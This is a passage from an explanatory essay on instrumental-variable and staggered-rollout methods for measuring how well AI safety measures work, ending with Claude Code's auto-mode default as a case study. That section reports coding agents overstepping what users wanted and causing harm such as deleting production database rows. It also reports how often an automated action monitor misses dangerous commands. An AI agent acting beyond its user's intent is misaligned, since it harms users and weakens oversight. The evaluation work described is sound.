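Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl observed in 1997 that independence, exclusion and monotonicity together imply inequalities that researchers can check. For each outcome y, which here is an incident (1) or no incident (0),

P(Y = y, D = 1 | Z = 1) ≥ P(Y = y, D = 1 | Z = 0)

P(Y = y, D = 0 | Z = 0) ≥ P(Y = y, D = 0 | Z = 1),

where P stands for a share of the half in question.

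Both inequalities must hold because the left side minus the right is a share of deployments, which can't be negative. These are the same subtractions that gave the compliers' two incident rates. The difference is the share of deployments that are compliers and have outcome y with the measure on in the first inequality, and with the measure off in the second.

In the original invented example, all four differences are positive:

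| Outcome and setting | Encouraged | Not encouraged | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, measure on | 1.4% | 0.2% | 1.2 |
| No incident, measure on | 38.6% | 9.8% | 28.8 |
| Incident, measure off | 9.0% | 11.4% | 2.4 |
| No incident, measure off | 51.0% | 78.6% | 27.6 |

The first two differences add up to 30, the complier share, and so do the last two.

Suppose instead that 6,000, not 4,500, of the encouraged deployments with the measure off had an incident. The third difference would be −0.6 points, so at least one assumption would be false. There might be defiers, or the message might have made never-takers less careful, which would violate exclusion. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (Miranda, 2026) proposes a method for telling these two violations apart.

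Because chance can make a small difference negative, researchers need a formal test. Kitagawa (2015) developed one in *A Test for Instrument Validity* and proved that no other check on the same data could detect more violations of the assumptions. Later work made the test easier to apply. A violation in one group of customers can disappear in the overall figures, so *Instrument Validity Tests with Causal Forests* uses machine learning to search for groups in which the inequalities fail. A simpler check, which uses no incident data, is whether the message lowered uptake in any group.

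### Why passing the tests proves little

The tests can refute the assumptions but cannot confirm them, however much data there is. In the sign-reversal example, suppose the measure lowers the compliers' incident rate from 8% to 6% and the defiers' from 20% to 4%. The four differences, in the same order as the table, are 1.9, 28.1, 1.8 and 28.2 points, so the data pass the tests. The developer would calculate an incident rate for compliers of 6.0% with the measure off and 6.3% with it on. With 100,000 deployments, the 95% interval for the effect would run from a 1.0-point fall to a 1.6-point rise, which excludes the true 2-point fall among compliers.

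Now suppose the measure reduces risk to zero, from 2% for compliers and 16% for defiers. The effects are the same as before, but the third difference is now −0.1 points, which violates an inequality. But with 100,000 deployments, that difference is only about half a standard error, so the test would very probably not detect the violation.

For any data that satisfy the inequalities, Kitagawa's *Supplement to “A Test for Instrument Validity”* (2015) constructs two populations that would produce them, one in which the instrument is valid and one in which it is not. In the invalid population, all the compliers and defiers are in the unencouraged half. A developer that assigned the message at random can rule out that population, but not the sign-reversal example, where assignment is random and exclusion holds. *Phase transition of the monotonicity assumption in learning local average treatment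 effects* (2021) proves that many populations without defiers produce the same data as populations with a few defiers and an effect of the opposite sign.

A pass is especially uninformative when the first stage is large, because the inequalities would hold automatically if every deployment followed its encouragement. A rejection is stronger evidence than it may seem. According to de Chaisemartin's *Supplement to “Tolerating defiance?”* (2017), Kitagawa's test allows for defiers as long as an equally large group of compliers has the same outcomes as the defiers, both with the measure on and with it off. So a rejection suggests that there are defiers whom no such group offsets, or that another assumption is false.

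Since the tests can't rule out defiers, a developer can ask how many it would take to overturn its conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence* (2026) calculates this for a simulated population with an estimated effect of 0.5. If the instrument is as good as random, the effect on compliers must be positive unless more than 25% of the population are defiers. This threshold is lower if the instrument is not quite random. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives bounds on the complier effect for any assumed limit on defiers.

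The result in the original invented example is robust to defiers. If the measure caused incidents among defiers, the message would prevent those incidents by getting them to turn the measure off, which would make the measure look more protective than it is. But only 0.2% of unencouraged deployments had both the measure on and an incident, so this could explain at most 0.2 points of the 1.2-point reduction. At least 1.0 point must come from compliers, who make up at most 40% of deployments if defiers make up at most 10%. The measure must therefore lower compliers' incident rate by at least 2.5 points, provided that independence and exclusion hold and ignoring chance.

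### Bail judges in Philadelphia

Słoczyński and colleagues applied these tests to data on 331,971 arrests in Philadelphia from a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson. The question is whether detaining defendants before trial leads to longer sentences. The instrument is whether the most lenient bail judge heard the case, and the assignment of cases to that judge was close to random.

Monotonicity would require a more lenient judge to release everyone a stricter judge would release. De Chaisemartin explains why that is doubtful. Suppose one judge considers only the severity of the offence, while another is gentler with poor defendants and harsher with well-off ones. If most defendants are poor, the second judge is more lenient on average but detains some well-off people whom the first would release.

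The tests clearly reject the assumptions. The p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if the assumptions were true, is 0.0001 for the Balke–Pearl inequalities and 0.0002 for the check that the lenient judge did not raise detention in any group. The second check does not use data on sentences, so a failure of exclusion can't explain its result. If the assignment of judges was as good as random, monotonicity must be false, and exclusion may be false too. The same tests found no evidence against the instruments in the Oregon health insurance and 401(k) studies.

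The estimated effect of detention on the maximum sentence depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Extra days | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 666 | 233 |
| Separate first stages, two-stage least squares | 130 | 43 |
| Separate first stages, jackknife (two versions) | 51 and 56 | 91 and 99 |

Separate first stages remove the negative weights, but they require dividing the cases by offence, race, gender and period. This creates many instruments, which bias the estimate. The jackknife reduces this bias by predicting each defendant's detention from a first stage estimated without that defendant's case.

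The last two estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but they do not rule out an effect of detention, since both 95% intervals include an increase of 200 days. They also assume weak monotonicity, which means that within each combination of offence, race, gender and period, the lenient judge cannot be stricter than the other judges with some defendants and gentler with others. Słoczyński and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a judge's relative leniency depends on only a few recorded characteristics. They also note that Stevenson relied on a different jackknife method with many instruments rather than the standard regression.

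An AI developer could run into the same problem if it used randomly assigned account managers as its encouragement. The manager who gets the most customers to turn on a safety measure might persuade many banks but put off software companies that would have adopted it under another manager. Comparing the managers' uptake within each industry would reveal this, unless the manager also persuaded enough other software companies to offset the ones put off.

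## Compared with what: the protection compliers would otherwise have had

The complier effect compares a complier's risk with the measure on to its risk with the measure off, but "off" can cover very different situations. Suppose the measure is an automated check that blocks dangerous commands from a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. One customer without the check reads every command before approving it, while another lets the agent run any command. The logs record the measure as off for both, although the check would probably add much less protection for the first.

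### One average, two comparisons

Suppose the measure in the invented example is a check of this kind. Half of the compliers would otherwise review commands by hand, and half would have no check at all:

| What compliers would otherwise do | Share of deployments | Incident rate without the measure | Incident rate with it | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by hand | 15% | 5% | 4% | 1 |
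| Have no check | 15% | 11% | 4% | 7 |
| All compliers | 30% | 8% | 4% | 4 |

The complier effect is the same 4-point fall as before, but neither group's own fall is 4 points. If a quarter of the compliers would otherwise review by hand and three-quarters would have no check, the complier effect would be a fall of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5 points. The fall would be larger because more compliers would otherwise have no check, not because the measure had improved.

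The average can also hide harm. Suppose the check is less reliable than a careful person, so it raises the incident rate by 1 point among compliers who would otherwise have had human review, while lowering it by 7 points among those who would otherwise have had no check. If the two groups are the same size, the complier effect is a 3-point fall, and a developer might wrongly conclude that its check is better than human review. If only one complier in eight would otherwise have had no check, the effect would be zero.

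The developer can estimate the mix from its logs, provided they distinguish the two ways of having the measure off. Suppose that three-quarters of the never-takers review by hand and the rest have no check:

| | Measure on | Review by hand | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Not encouraged | 10% | 60% | 30% |

The message reduced each of the last two shares by 15 points, so half of the compliers came from each group. This calculation assumes that the message didn't also move deployments between the two groups. If it led some never-takers to start reviewing commands by hand, this split would be wrong, and so would the Wald ratio, because exclusion would fail.

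The same subtraction, applied to incidents, gives the 5% and 11% incident rates that the two groups of compliers have without the measure. But it can't give their separate rates with the measure on. Once a complier turns the measure on, nothing in that period's logs shows which group it came from, so the developer sees only the average of 4%. Both groups might have a rate of 4%, in which case the rate falls by 1 point for the former reviewers and 7 for the others. Or the former reviewers might have a rate of 2% and the others 6%, in which case the falls are 3 and 5 points.

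Comparing two segments of customers with different mixes looks like a way out. Suppose the complier effect is a 4-point fall among small customers, whose compliers are split equally, and a 5.5-point fall among large ones, whose split is 25/75. If r is the fall for reviewers and b is the fall for those with no check, then

0.5r + 0.5b = 4

0.25r + 0.75b = 5.5,

which gives r = 1 and b = 7. But this assumes that r and b are the same in both segments. If the true falls were 3 and 5 points among small customers and 4 and 6 among large ones, the two complier effects would still be 4 and 5.5. The developer would then calculate a gap of 6 points between reviewers and the rest when the true gap is 2.

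### Head Start

Economists have faced this problem with Head Start, an American preschool programme for children from low-income families. In the Head Start Impact Study, a lottery decided which applicants were offered a place. Some children without a place stayed at home, while others went to a different preschool. *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (Kline and Walters, 2016) reports that Head Start drew roughly a third of its participants from competing programmes.

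Attending Head Start raised compliers' test scores by about 0.25 standard deviations on average. Kline and Walters estimated a gain of about 0.37 standard deviations for children who would otherwise have stayed at home, and no clear gain for those who would have gone to another preschool. These estimates match the average if about two-thirds of compliers would otherwise have stayed at home, since two-thirds of 0.37 is about 0.25. An analyst who looked only at the average might have judged Head Start a weak preschool, even though it was about as good as other preschools and much better than staying at home.

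The lottery alone could establish the average and the mix, but not the two separate effects. Kline and Walters estimated those by using the fact that an offer changed the choices of some kinds of household more than others. They had to assume these differences in response affected scores only through the type of care a child received. They also needed a statistical model of how families choose, in which the unobserved reasons for a choice are related to test scores in the same way for every kind of household. This last assumption is weaker than assuming equal effects in every segment, as in the two equations above, but randomisation doesn't guarantee it.

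A developer may have an easier option, because a deployment usually has earlier settings to look up, whereas a child starting preschool often has no earlier preschool. If the developer recorded how each deployment handled commands just before the message went out, it could calculate one Wald ratio for deployments that had reviewed commands and another for those that had no check. It would need to assume only that, without the message, compliers would have kept handling commands the same way.

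Kline and Walters also showed that a programme's net cost depends on the alternative. Many of the competing preschools received public money, so a child who moved to Head Start freed some of that money. Counting those savings pushed Head Start's benefit-cost ratio well above one under a wide range of assumptions. Likewise, an automated check that replaces manual review may save much staff time even if it prevents few incidents.

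### A new default in Claude Code

In 2026 Anthropic changed a default that raises the same questions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode that asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, an automated check reviews actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company launched auto mode as an opt-in preview on 24 March and made it generally available on 10 July.

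On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that the change had taken effect. Auto mode stayed opt-in for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider.

Reading this as an instrumental-variable study is an outside interpretation, not how Anthropic presented it. The measure is auto mode, and a deployment is one account. The encouragement is the new default and the notices that came with it, and the accounts on the other plans are the unencouraged group. Anthropic did not assign plans at random. A company that buys an Enterprise plan probably differs from a hobbyist on Pro in its staff, code and other defences, so a simple comparison of their incident rates would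 violate the independence assumption. Methods for phased changes compare trends instead, but they make their own assumptions.

An account with auto mode off could be in any of the five other modes listed in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. One, for locked-down scripts, refuses anything the user hasn't approved in advance, while another bypasses nearly all permission checks. Moving to auto mode would loosen the controls on an account that had required advance approval and tighten them on one that had bypassed the checks.

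In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, an early version of the check missed 17%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already acknowledged that whether this is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". It called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been bypassing permission checks, but arguably a regression for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand.

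### Whom the default probably moved

The most likely compliers are people who had never chosen a starting mode. They would have started in manual mode before 14 August and in auto mode afterwards, unless they switched back to manual.

Before the change, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. That figure does not measure the share of compliers who would otherwise have had no check. Users who had set bypassing as their default would keep it unless they accepted a one-time prompt to switch, which Anthropic said they "may" get, so users who bypassed checks are probably underrepresented among the compliers. The figure also counts sessions rather than users, so it gives the most weight to the heaviest users.

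However, many of the compliers who came from manual mode probably weren't reviewing much. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands, as Anthropic accepts. But by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Also, 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

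The always-takers are accounts that had already adopted auto mode, or would have done so without the new default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it at launch as a middle path between approving every action and skipping all checks, so it could attract people from both sides. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes three companies that adopted it:

- At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer had been building a home-made check that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.
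- At Gusto, a technology company serving small businesses, one engineer wanted the pace of bypassing permission checks without the exposure.
- Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, had been maintaining lists of approved commands by hand.

The never-takers are accounts that a user or administrator pinned to another mode, and people who switched back. For a while, a bug also kept the default from moving some accounts. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.251 fixed a bug that made the first launch on a fresh installation start in manual mode instead of auto mode.

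The default and the prompt to switch probably have different compliers. The default mostly changes the setting for people who have never touched it, while the prompt reaches people who chose another setting, including those who bypass permission checks.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's closest figures to an incident rate come from May and June 2026, before the new default. They cover sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious unintended harm, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

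These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing the risk per session also requires knowing how often each mode's sessions are flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Applying Anthropic's percentages gives 63 sessions with serious harm in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, which would make auto mode slightly more dangerous per session. Auto mode is more dangerous by this measure whenever the systems flag its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates, but they could well differ, because longer sessions contain more actions that might trigger a flag.

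The users had also chosen their own modes. Auto mode was still opt-in, so its users were early adopters, most of whom would be always-takers when the default changed. They may have been more experienced. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users may avoid more mistakes, or they may give the agent harder and riskier work.

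People also change modes to suit the task, which could produce much of the gap. The Gusto engineer leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, and checks each action by hand, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. A severe incident is much more likely in a session that touches production systems, so this habit puts the most dangerous sessions in the manual group. Auto mode would therefore look safer even if its check were no better than a person's.

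Auto mode may still help, but the 3.9-point difference compares users with non-users, like the misleading comparison in the invented example, and flagging complicates it further. The difference also covers only one alternative. Anthropic gave no corresponding figure for sessions with permission checks bypassed, where auto mode might help most.

### The test with paid testers

Anthropic's controlled study avoids the problem of users choosing their own mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

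Because the check and the testers faced the same commands, the difference can't be due to people choosing auto mode for safer work. The difference is strong evidence that the check recognises dangerous commands better than these testers did. The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

However, the study measured detection rather than incidents. An incident occurs only if the agent attempts something dangerous, the person or check lets it through, and it does damage. The testers missed 910 commands and auto mode missed 116, or 87% fewer. The complier effect would be a similar percentage reduction in incidents only if the agent attempted dangerous actions equally often in both modes, the missed actions were equally harmful, and compliers reviewed prompts about as carelessly as the testers.

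The last condition is the hardest to judge. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't destroy anything of theirs. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Compliers working on their own code might be more careful, or more tired of prompts.

If compliers resemble the testers, the mix of alternatives matters much less than in the invented example. Auto mode cuts misses by 87% compared with people who miss 86% of dangerous commands, and by 89% compared with no check at all. But someone who reviewed carefully enough to catch 95% would miss more than twice as many commands after switching to auto mode. How much the alternative matters therefore depends on the compliers' detection rate in manual mode, and results from paid testers are only a rough guide to that rate.

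The planted commands may also have been easier to recognise than real ones. The early version of the check missed 17% of the 52 real cases, compared with 11% in this study. That sample is small, and Anthropic has since improved the check, but clearly dangerous commands are presumably easier to spot than ambiguous ones the user might have wanted.

### More work and a price cut

Auto mode may also change how much the agent does. Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto-mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Some of that difference could have existed before they adopted auto mode, as it did among the early adopters in the productivity study described earlier. Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

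If auto mode causes the extra work and that work causes incidents, those incidents are part of the measure's effect on a deployment. They come through uptake, so they don't violate exclusion. With the miss rates from the paid testers, a 25% increase in the number of dangerous commands would shrink the reduction in missed commands from 87% to 84%. That number would have to rise almost eightfold to cancel the benefit.

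For some work, the alternative to auto mode is no session at all. The Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, which the engineer says only auto mode makes possible. If nobody would have stayed up to approve its actions, and Nuro didn't allow engineers to skip permission checks, the risk from that session would otherwise have been zero. Counting incidents per account includes the risk from such additional sessions, which a comparison of incidents per session misses. Dividing by pull requests afterwards would measure harm per unit of work instead, and the groups would no longer be comparable because auto mode itself affects how much work gets done.

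On 7 August, a week before the new default, Anthropic stopped charging users on the same four plans for the small amount of extra computation the automated check uses. An analyst who dated the encouragement to 14 August would count anyone the price cut had persuaded in the previous week as an always-taker. Treating the two changes as a single encouragement avoids that error, but the compliers are then the accounts that use the check because of the two changes combined. The price cut also saved existing users money, which could violate exclusion in the same way as a discount, but the charge was small, so a large bias is unlikely.

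The plans had different defaults for between five and six and a half weeks, which is a short time in which to observe rare incidents. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode became the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions generally with version 2.1.283. That change came between 18 September, when Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* dates the earlier version 2.1.277, and 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) described the wider default in *Claude Code Modes Compared*.

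As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published incident figures from after the change. Its account logs could supply much of the missing data, including the mode each account used before 14 August. That would allow separate estimates for people who had reviewed by hand and people who had bypassed permission checks. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default. From the following week, most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Enterprise organisations would follow after their administrators had been notified.

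## Staggered rollouts: different compliers at different dates

A developer that wants a measure on many deployments usually introduces it to one plan, region or industry at a time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's new default, rather than messaging a random half of the deployments. In such a staggered rollout, the groups still waiting can serve as a comparison for those already reached. The quality of this comparison depends on how the developer set the dates, and which method to use depends on whether customers can decline the measure.

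Suppose first that the rollout turns the measure on for every deployment it reaches, and that no deployment has it earlier. A deployment then has the measure only if the rollout has reached it, so the developer can compare incidents directly and needs no instrument. *Model-assisted inference for dynamic causal effects in staggered rollout cluster randomized experiments* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies this design with randomly drawn dates. If one group is scheduled for March and another for June, neither has the measure in February, so a difference between their incident rates that month is an effect of anticipation. In April, the difference is the effect of having the measure compared with waiting for it. By July both groups have it, and any difference comes from the March group having had it three months longer.

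Even if a developer forces the measure on every deployment, it still has to divide by the first stage if some customers already had the measure. In the invented example, forcing it on everyone would change the setting of only 90% of deployments, so the developer would divide the change in incidents by 0.90.

If customers can decline, the arrival of the rollout is an encouragement. When the developer draws the dates at random, the groups already reached and those still waiting differ only by chance, and the basic theorem applies separately at each date. The groups may have differed from the start if the developer chose the dates, so the developer then has to compare how they change over time.

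### When the developer chooses the dates

Miyaji (2026), in *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, sets out a method for this case. The invented example can be adapted to it. The developer sends its message to one group of deployments and plans to message a second group later:

| | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake, group reached | 10% | 45% | +35 |
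| Uptake, group waiting | 10% | 15% | +5 |
| Incident rate, group reached | 11.6% | 10.9% | −0.7 |
| Incident rate, group waiting | 11.6% | 12.1% | +0.5 |

The waiting group shows what would have happened without the message. Uptake would have risen by 5 points, so the message raised it by 30 points. Incidents would have risen by half a point, so the message lowered them by 1.2 points. Dividing −1.2 by 0.30 gives a fall of 4 points, as in the original example.

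A before-and-after comparison of the first group would give −0.7 / 0.35, or −2 points, because the background rise in incidents offsets part of the reduction. Comparing the two groups after the message works here only because they started with the same incident rate. If the first group had been riskier from the start, going from 14.6% to 13.9%, that comparison would give +6 points, while comparing the changes in the two groups would still give −4.

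Miyaji calls the deployments that the rollout reaches at the same date a cohort. The method estimates the effect on one cohort's compliers at one date:

E[Y_t(1) − Y_t(0) | E = e, D_t(e) > D_t(∞)].

E is the date at which the rollout reaches a deployment, and e is the cohort's date. D_t(e) is the setting the deployment would have at date t if the rollout reached it at e, and D_t(∞) is the setting it would have if the rollout never did. For the ratio to equal this effect, exclusion and monotonicity must hold at every date. The other main assumptions are:

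- Parallel trends in uptake: without the message, average uptake would have changed equally in both groups.
- Parallel trends in incidents: without the message, the incident rate would also have changed equally.
- No anticipation: nobody changes the setting early because the message is coming.
- No carryover: incidents in a period depend on the setting in that period and not on earlier settings.

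The two parallel-trends assumptions replace randomisation. The one about incidents concerns those that would have occurred with customers still making their own choices and uptake drifting from 10% to 15%. Miyaji contrasts this with the older fuzzy difference-in-differences framework, which assumes parallel trends in the incidents that would occur if nobody had the measure. That framework also requires uptake in the waiting group to stay the same, which it does not in these figures. It aims to estimate the effect for everyone who switched the measure on between the two dates, including those who would have done so without the message.

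Small departures from parallel trends matter because the method divides them by the first stage. If, without the message, incidents in the first group would have risen by 0.8 points instead of 0.5, the true effect would be −5.

Developers can check whether the groups moved together before the rollout, and Miyaji recommends doing so for both uptake and incidents. But the assumption is about what happens after the rollout, which this check doesn't cover. The check may also lack power. With 50,000 deployments in each group and incidents unrelated from one period to the next, the standard error of the difference in changes is about 0.29 points. A gap of 0.3 points between the trends would then have less than a one-in-five chance of being statistically significant, yet it would move the ratio by a full point. With rare incidents, the check would be even less informative.

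### Compliers who come and go

The definition above includes a date because a deployment can be a complier in March and something else in September. Suppose that in the invented example, a third of the original compliers would have turned the measure on within six months even without the message, so by then they are always-takers. Over the same six months, the operators of one in six never-takers have had a scare, remembered the message and clicked the button. Those deployments are now compliers, and the measure lowers their incident rate from 15% to 5%.

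Each change involves 10% of all deployments, so the first stage is still 30 points: uptake is now 50% with the message and 20% without. But the ratio is

(0.20 × −4 + 0.10 × −10) / 0.30 = −6.

The measure seems to have become 50% more effective, although its effect on each deployment has not changed. A developer that saw only the ratios might conclude that its engineers had improved the measure.

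The compliers' profile would show this change. Originally, 20% of compliers used live browsing before the message, compared with 70% of never-takers. If the deployments that switched groups were typical of the groups they left, the figure for compliers is now 37%. A developer should therefore calculate the compliers' profile at each date, along with the effect.

Summarising many effects in one number also requires choosing weights. Miyaji proposes weighting each cohort and date by its share of compliers, but advises researchers to choose weights that suit their question. A developer deciding whether to keep a measure would care most about the effects at the latest dates.

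### How the usual regression goes wrong

Researchers commonly analyse such rollouts with a single two-way fixed-effects instrumental regression, which includes a constant for every unit and every date and uses the arrival of the policy as the instrument for uptake. *Two-way fixed effects instrumental variable regressions in staggered DID-IV designs* (Miyaji, 2024) shows that the resulting estimate is a weighted average of all the possible ratios from two groups and two periods. In some of these ratios, the comparison group is one that the policy has already reached.

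Here is an invented rollout to two equally large groups, in which nobody has the measure until the message arrives:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake, first group | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Uptake, second group | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Incident rate, first group | 11.6% | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Incident rate, second group | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.0% |

Without the message, both groups would have stayed at 11.6%. In month 2, the measure lowers the incident rate among the first group's compliers by 2 points. Before month 3, the developer upgrades the measure's protection for coding agents, which only the first group uses. The effect grows to 7 points in the first group and is 2 points in the second.

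The regression averages two ratios. From month 1 to month 2, it compares the first group with the waiting second group and correctly gives −2. From month 2 to month 3, it uses the first group as the comparison for the second. The second group's incident rate falls by 0.6 points, but the first group's falls by 1.5 because of the upgrade, so the second group seems to do 0.9 points worse. Dividing by 0.30 gives +3. The two ratios get equal weight here, so the regression estimate is +0.5, and a measure that protects everyone who takes it up appears slightly harmful.

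Using the already-reached group as a comparison would not bias the estimate if the message's effects on uptake and incidents were stable over time. Miyaji also shows that drawing the dates at random does not remove the bias that arises when those effects change, because the regression would still use the same comparisons.

The remedy is to calculate each ratio separately, using only groups that are still waiting as the comparison, and then average the ratios with chosen weights. In the example, this leaves only the estimate of −2 for month 2. The effect in month 3, when the measure works best, can't be estimated because no group is still waiting. A developer that wants to know how protection changes over time has to hold one group back until the study ends.

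### Schooling in Britain and Northern Ireland

Miyaji's own application estimates the effect of an extra year of school on earnings. Britain raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, and Northern Ireland followed in 1957. The economist Philip Oreopoulos had used this difference in timing as an instrument for schooling. The outcome is the logarithm of annual earnings, so an estimate of 0.10 means that each extra year of schooling raises earnings by roughly 10%.

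| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed-effects instrumental regression | −0.009 | −0.090 to 0.072 |
| Miyaji's method | 0.240 | 0.047 to 0.434 |
| Miyaji's method, adjusted for age | 0.164 | −0.012 to 0.340 |

The regression includes people who turned 14 between 1957 and 1965, when both places had the higher school-leaving age, and uses Northern Ireland's newly affected pupils as a comparison for Britain's. Miyaji's method drops those years. The age adjustment matters because later British cohorts were older when surveyed than their Northern Irish counterparts, and older workers tend to earn more.

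Miyaji concludes that the return to schooling was substantial and that the choice of method matters. The second conclusion is safer, though age accounts for part of the contrast between the methods. When Oreopoulos added age controls to the conventional regression in 2008, it gave 0.108, much closer to the 0.164.

The first conclusion assumes that nobody acted early. Parliament had legislated for the change in 1944, so families and schools had three years' notice. When Miyaji allows for one, two or three years of anticipation, the estimates are −0.008, 0.105 and −0.004. With the age adjustment, all three are negative, and every interval includes zero. Miyaji notes that two other studies of the same reform found small or near-zero returns.

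### When the dates are random

Medical researchers call a rollout with random dates a stepped-wedge trial. Clusters, such as hospitals, all start without the intervention and switch to it in random order until every one has it. The design suits an organisation that insists on giving the intervention to everyone but can't do so all at once, which describes many AI developers.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance*, developed a method for stepped-wedge trials in which people can decline the treatment. They applied it to a trial of palliative care, which aims to improve the quality of life of seriously ill patients. The trial covered 11 American hospitals and about 24,000 patients between 2016 and 2018. At each step, one more hospital's system began ordering a palliative-care consultation by default for every eligible patient,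 and the clinician could cancel it. AI developers change defaults in much the same way, with an opt-out. Consultations went to 43.9% of patients with the default order and 16.6% of those without it.

The main outcome was the logarithm of the time spent in hospital. The trial's original analysis found that the default order had no clear effect on it, with an estimate of −0.0053 and an interval from −0.035 to 0.025. Its instrumental-variable analysis found that consultations significantly shortened stays, with an estimate of −0.096 and an interval from −0.175 to −0.016. These results are inconsistent, because a complier effect can differ from zero only if the effect of the encouragement does, and dividing −0.0053 by the 27-percentage-point difference in consultations gives only about −0.02. The two analyses used different statistical models.

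Zhang and colleagues compare switched and unswitched hospitals within each period, then average the results across periods. They test candidate complier effects as the Anderson–Rubin method does, so the two analyses can't contradict each other.

Their estimate of the complier effect is about −0.18, which would mean stays roughly 16% shorter. This effect is larger than the original estimate, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.07, so the trial does not establish that consultations shorten stays. They also ran a test that needs no approximation. The 11 hospitals could have switched in almost 40 million different orders, and after adjusting for patients' characteristics, a random order would produce a result as strong as the real one about 17% of the time.

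The trial had 24,000 patients, but it randomised the order of only 11 hospitals, and the number of hospitals limits what randomisation can show. In simulations, the method behind the original significant result produced too many false positives when one cluster switched at a time. A software company has an advantage because it can randomly assign a separate date to each of 100,000 deployments. It would lose that advantage only if it had to randomise deployments in clusters to keep displaced attacks within the same cluster.

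### Acting before the date

Zhang and colleagues' method assumes that a waiting hospital behaves the same whether its switch is two weeks or a year away. *On Anticipation Effect in Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another analysis of the same trial, casts doubt on that assumption. Palliative-care staff got training three months before their hospital's switch, and other clinical staff began hearing about the study two weeks before. In the period just before the switch, patients who had a consultation got it 0.59 days sooner than expected.

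Ignoring anticipation makes the effect look smaller, because the comparison hospitals already show part of it. The estimated reduction in waiting time was 1.23 days without an allowance for anticipation and 1.43 days with one. Neither figure comes from a clean randomised comparison, because the data cover only patients who had a consultation, and the default order changed who those patients were.

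Wang and colleagues also derive the size of the bias for a standard model with a constant treatment effect, and it is larger in rollouts with fewer steps. In a balanced trial with 11 steps, the bias is between 25% and 46% of the anticipation effect, depending on how strongly outcomes within a cluster are correlated. With four steps, it is between 60% and 100%.

AI developers often announce changes in advance, if only by a week, and operators can respond by adopting the measure early. Suppose that a third of the compliers in the first invented rollout, the worried ones, turn the measure on as soon as they hear the date. The measure lowers their incident rate by 8 points and the other compliers' by 2, so the average effect is still 4 points. But in the last period before the message, uptake is now 20% and the incident rate is 10.8%. The comparison of changes gives an effect on incidents of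 −0.4 points and a first stage of 20 points, so the ratio is −2 points. This is the effect for the other compliers only, because the early adopters were already using the measure before the message.

The developer can correct this by taking its baseline from before the announcement, but trends must then stay parallel for longer. Wang and colleagues recommend preventing the problem by revealing each cluster's date only shortly before the switch, or leaving a transition period out of the analysis. Operators in the waiting groups also read a public blog post, and some may adopt the measure at once. An announced discount could instead make them wait.

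### What else can happen during a rollout

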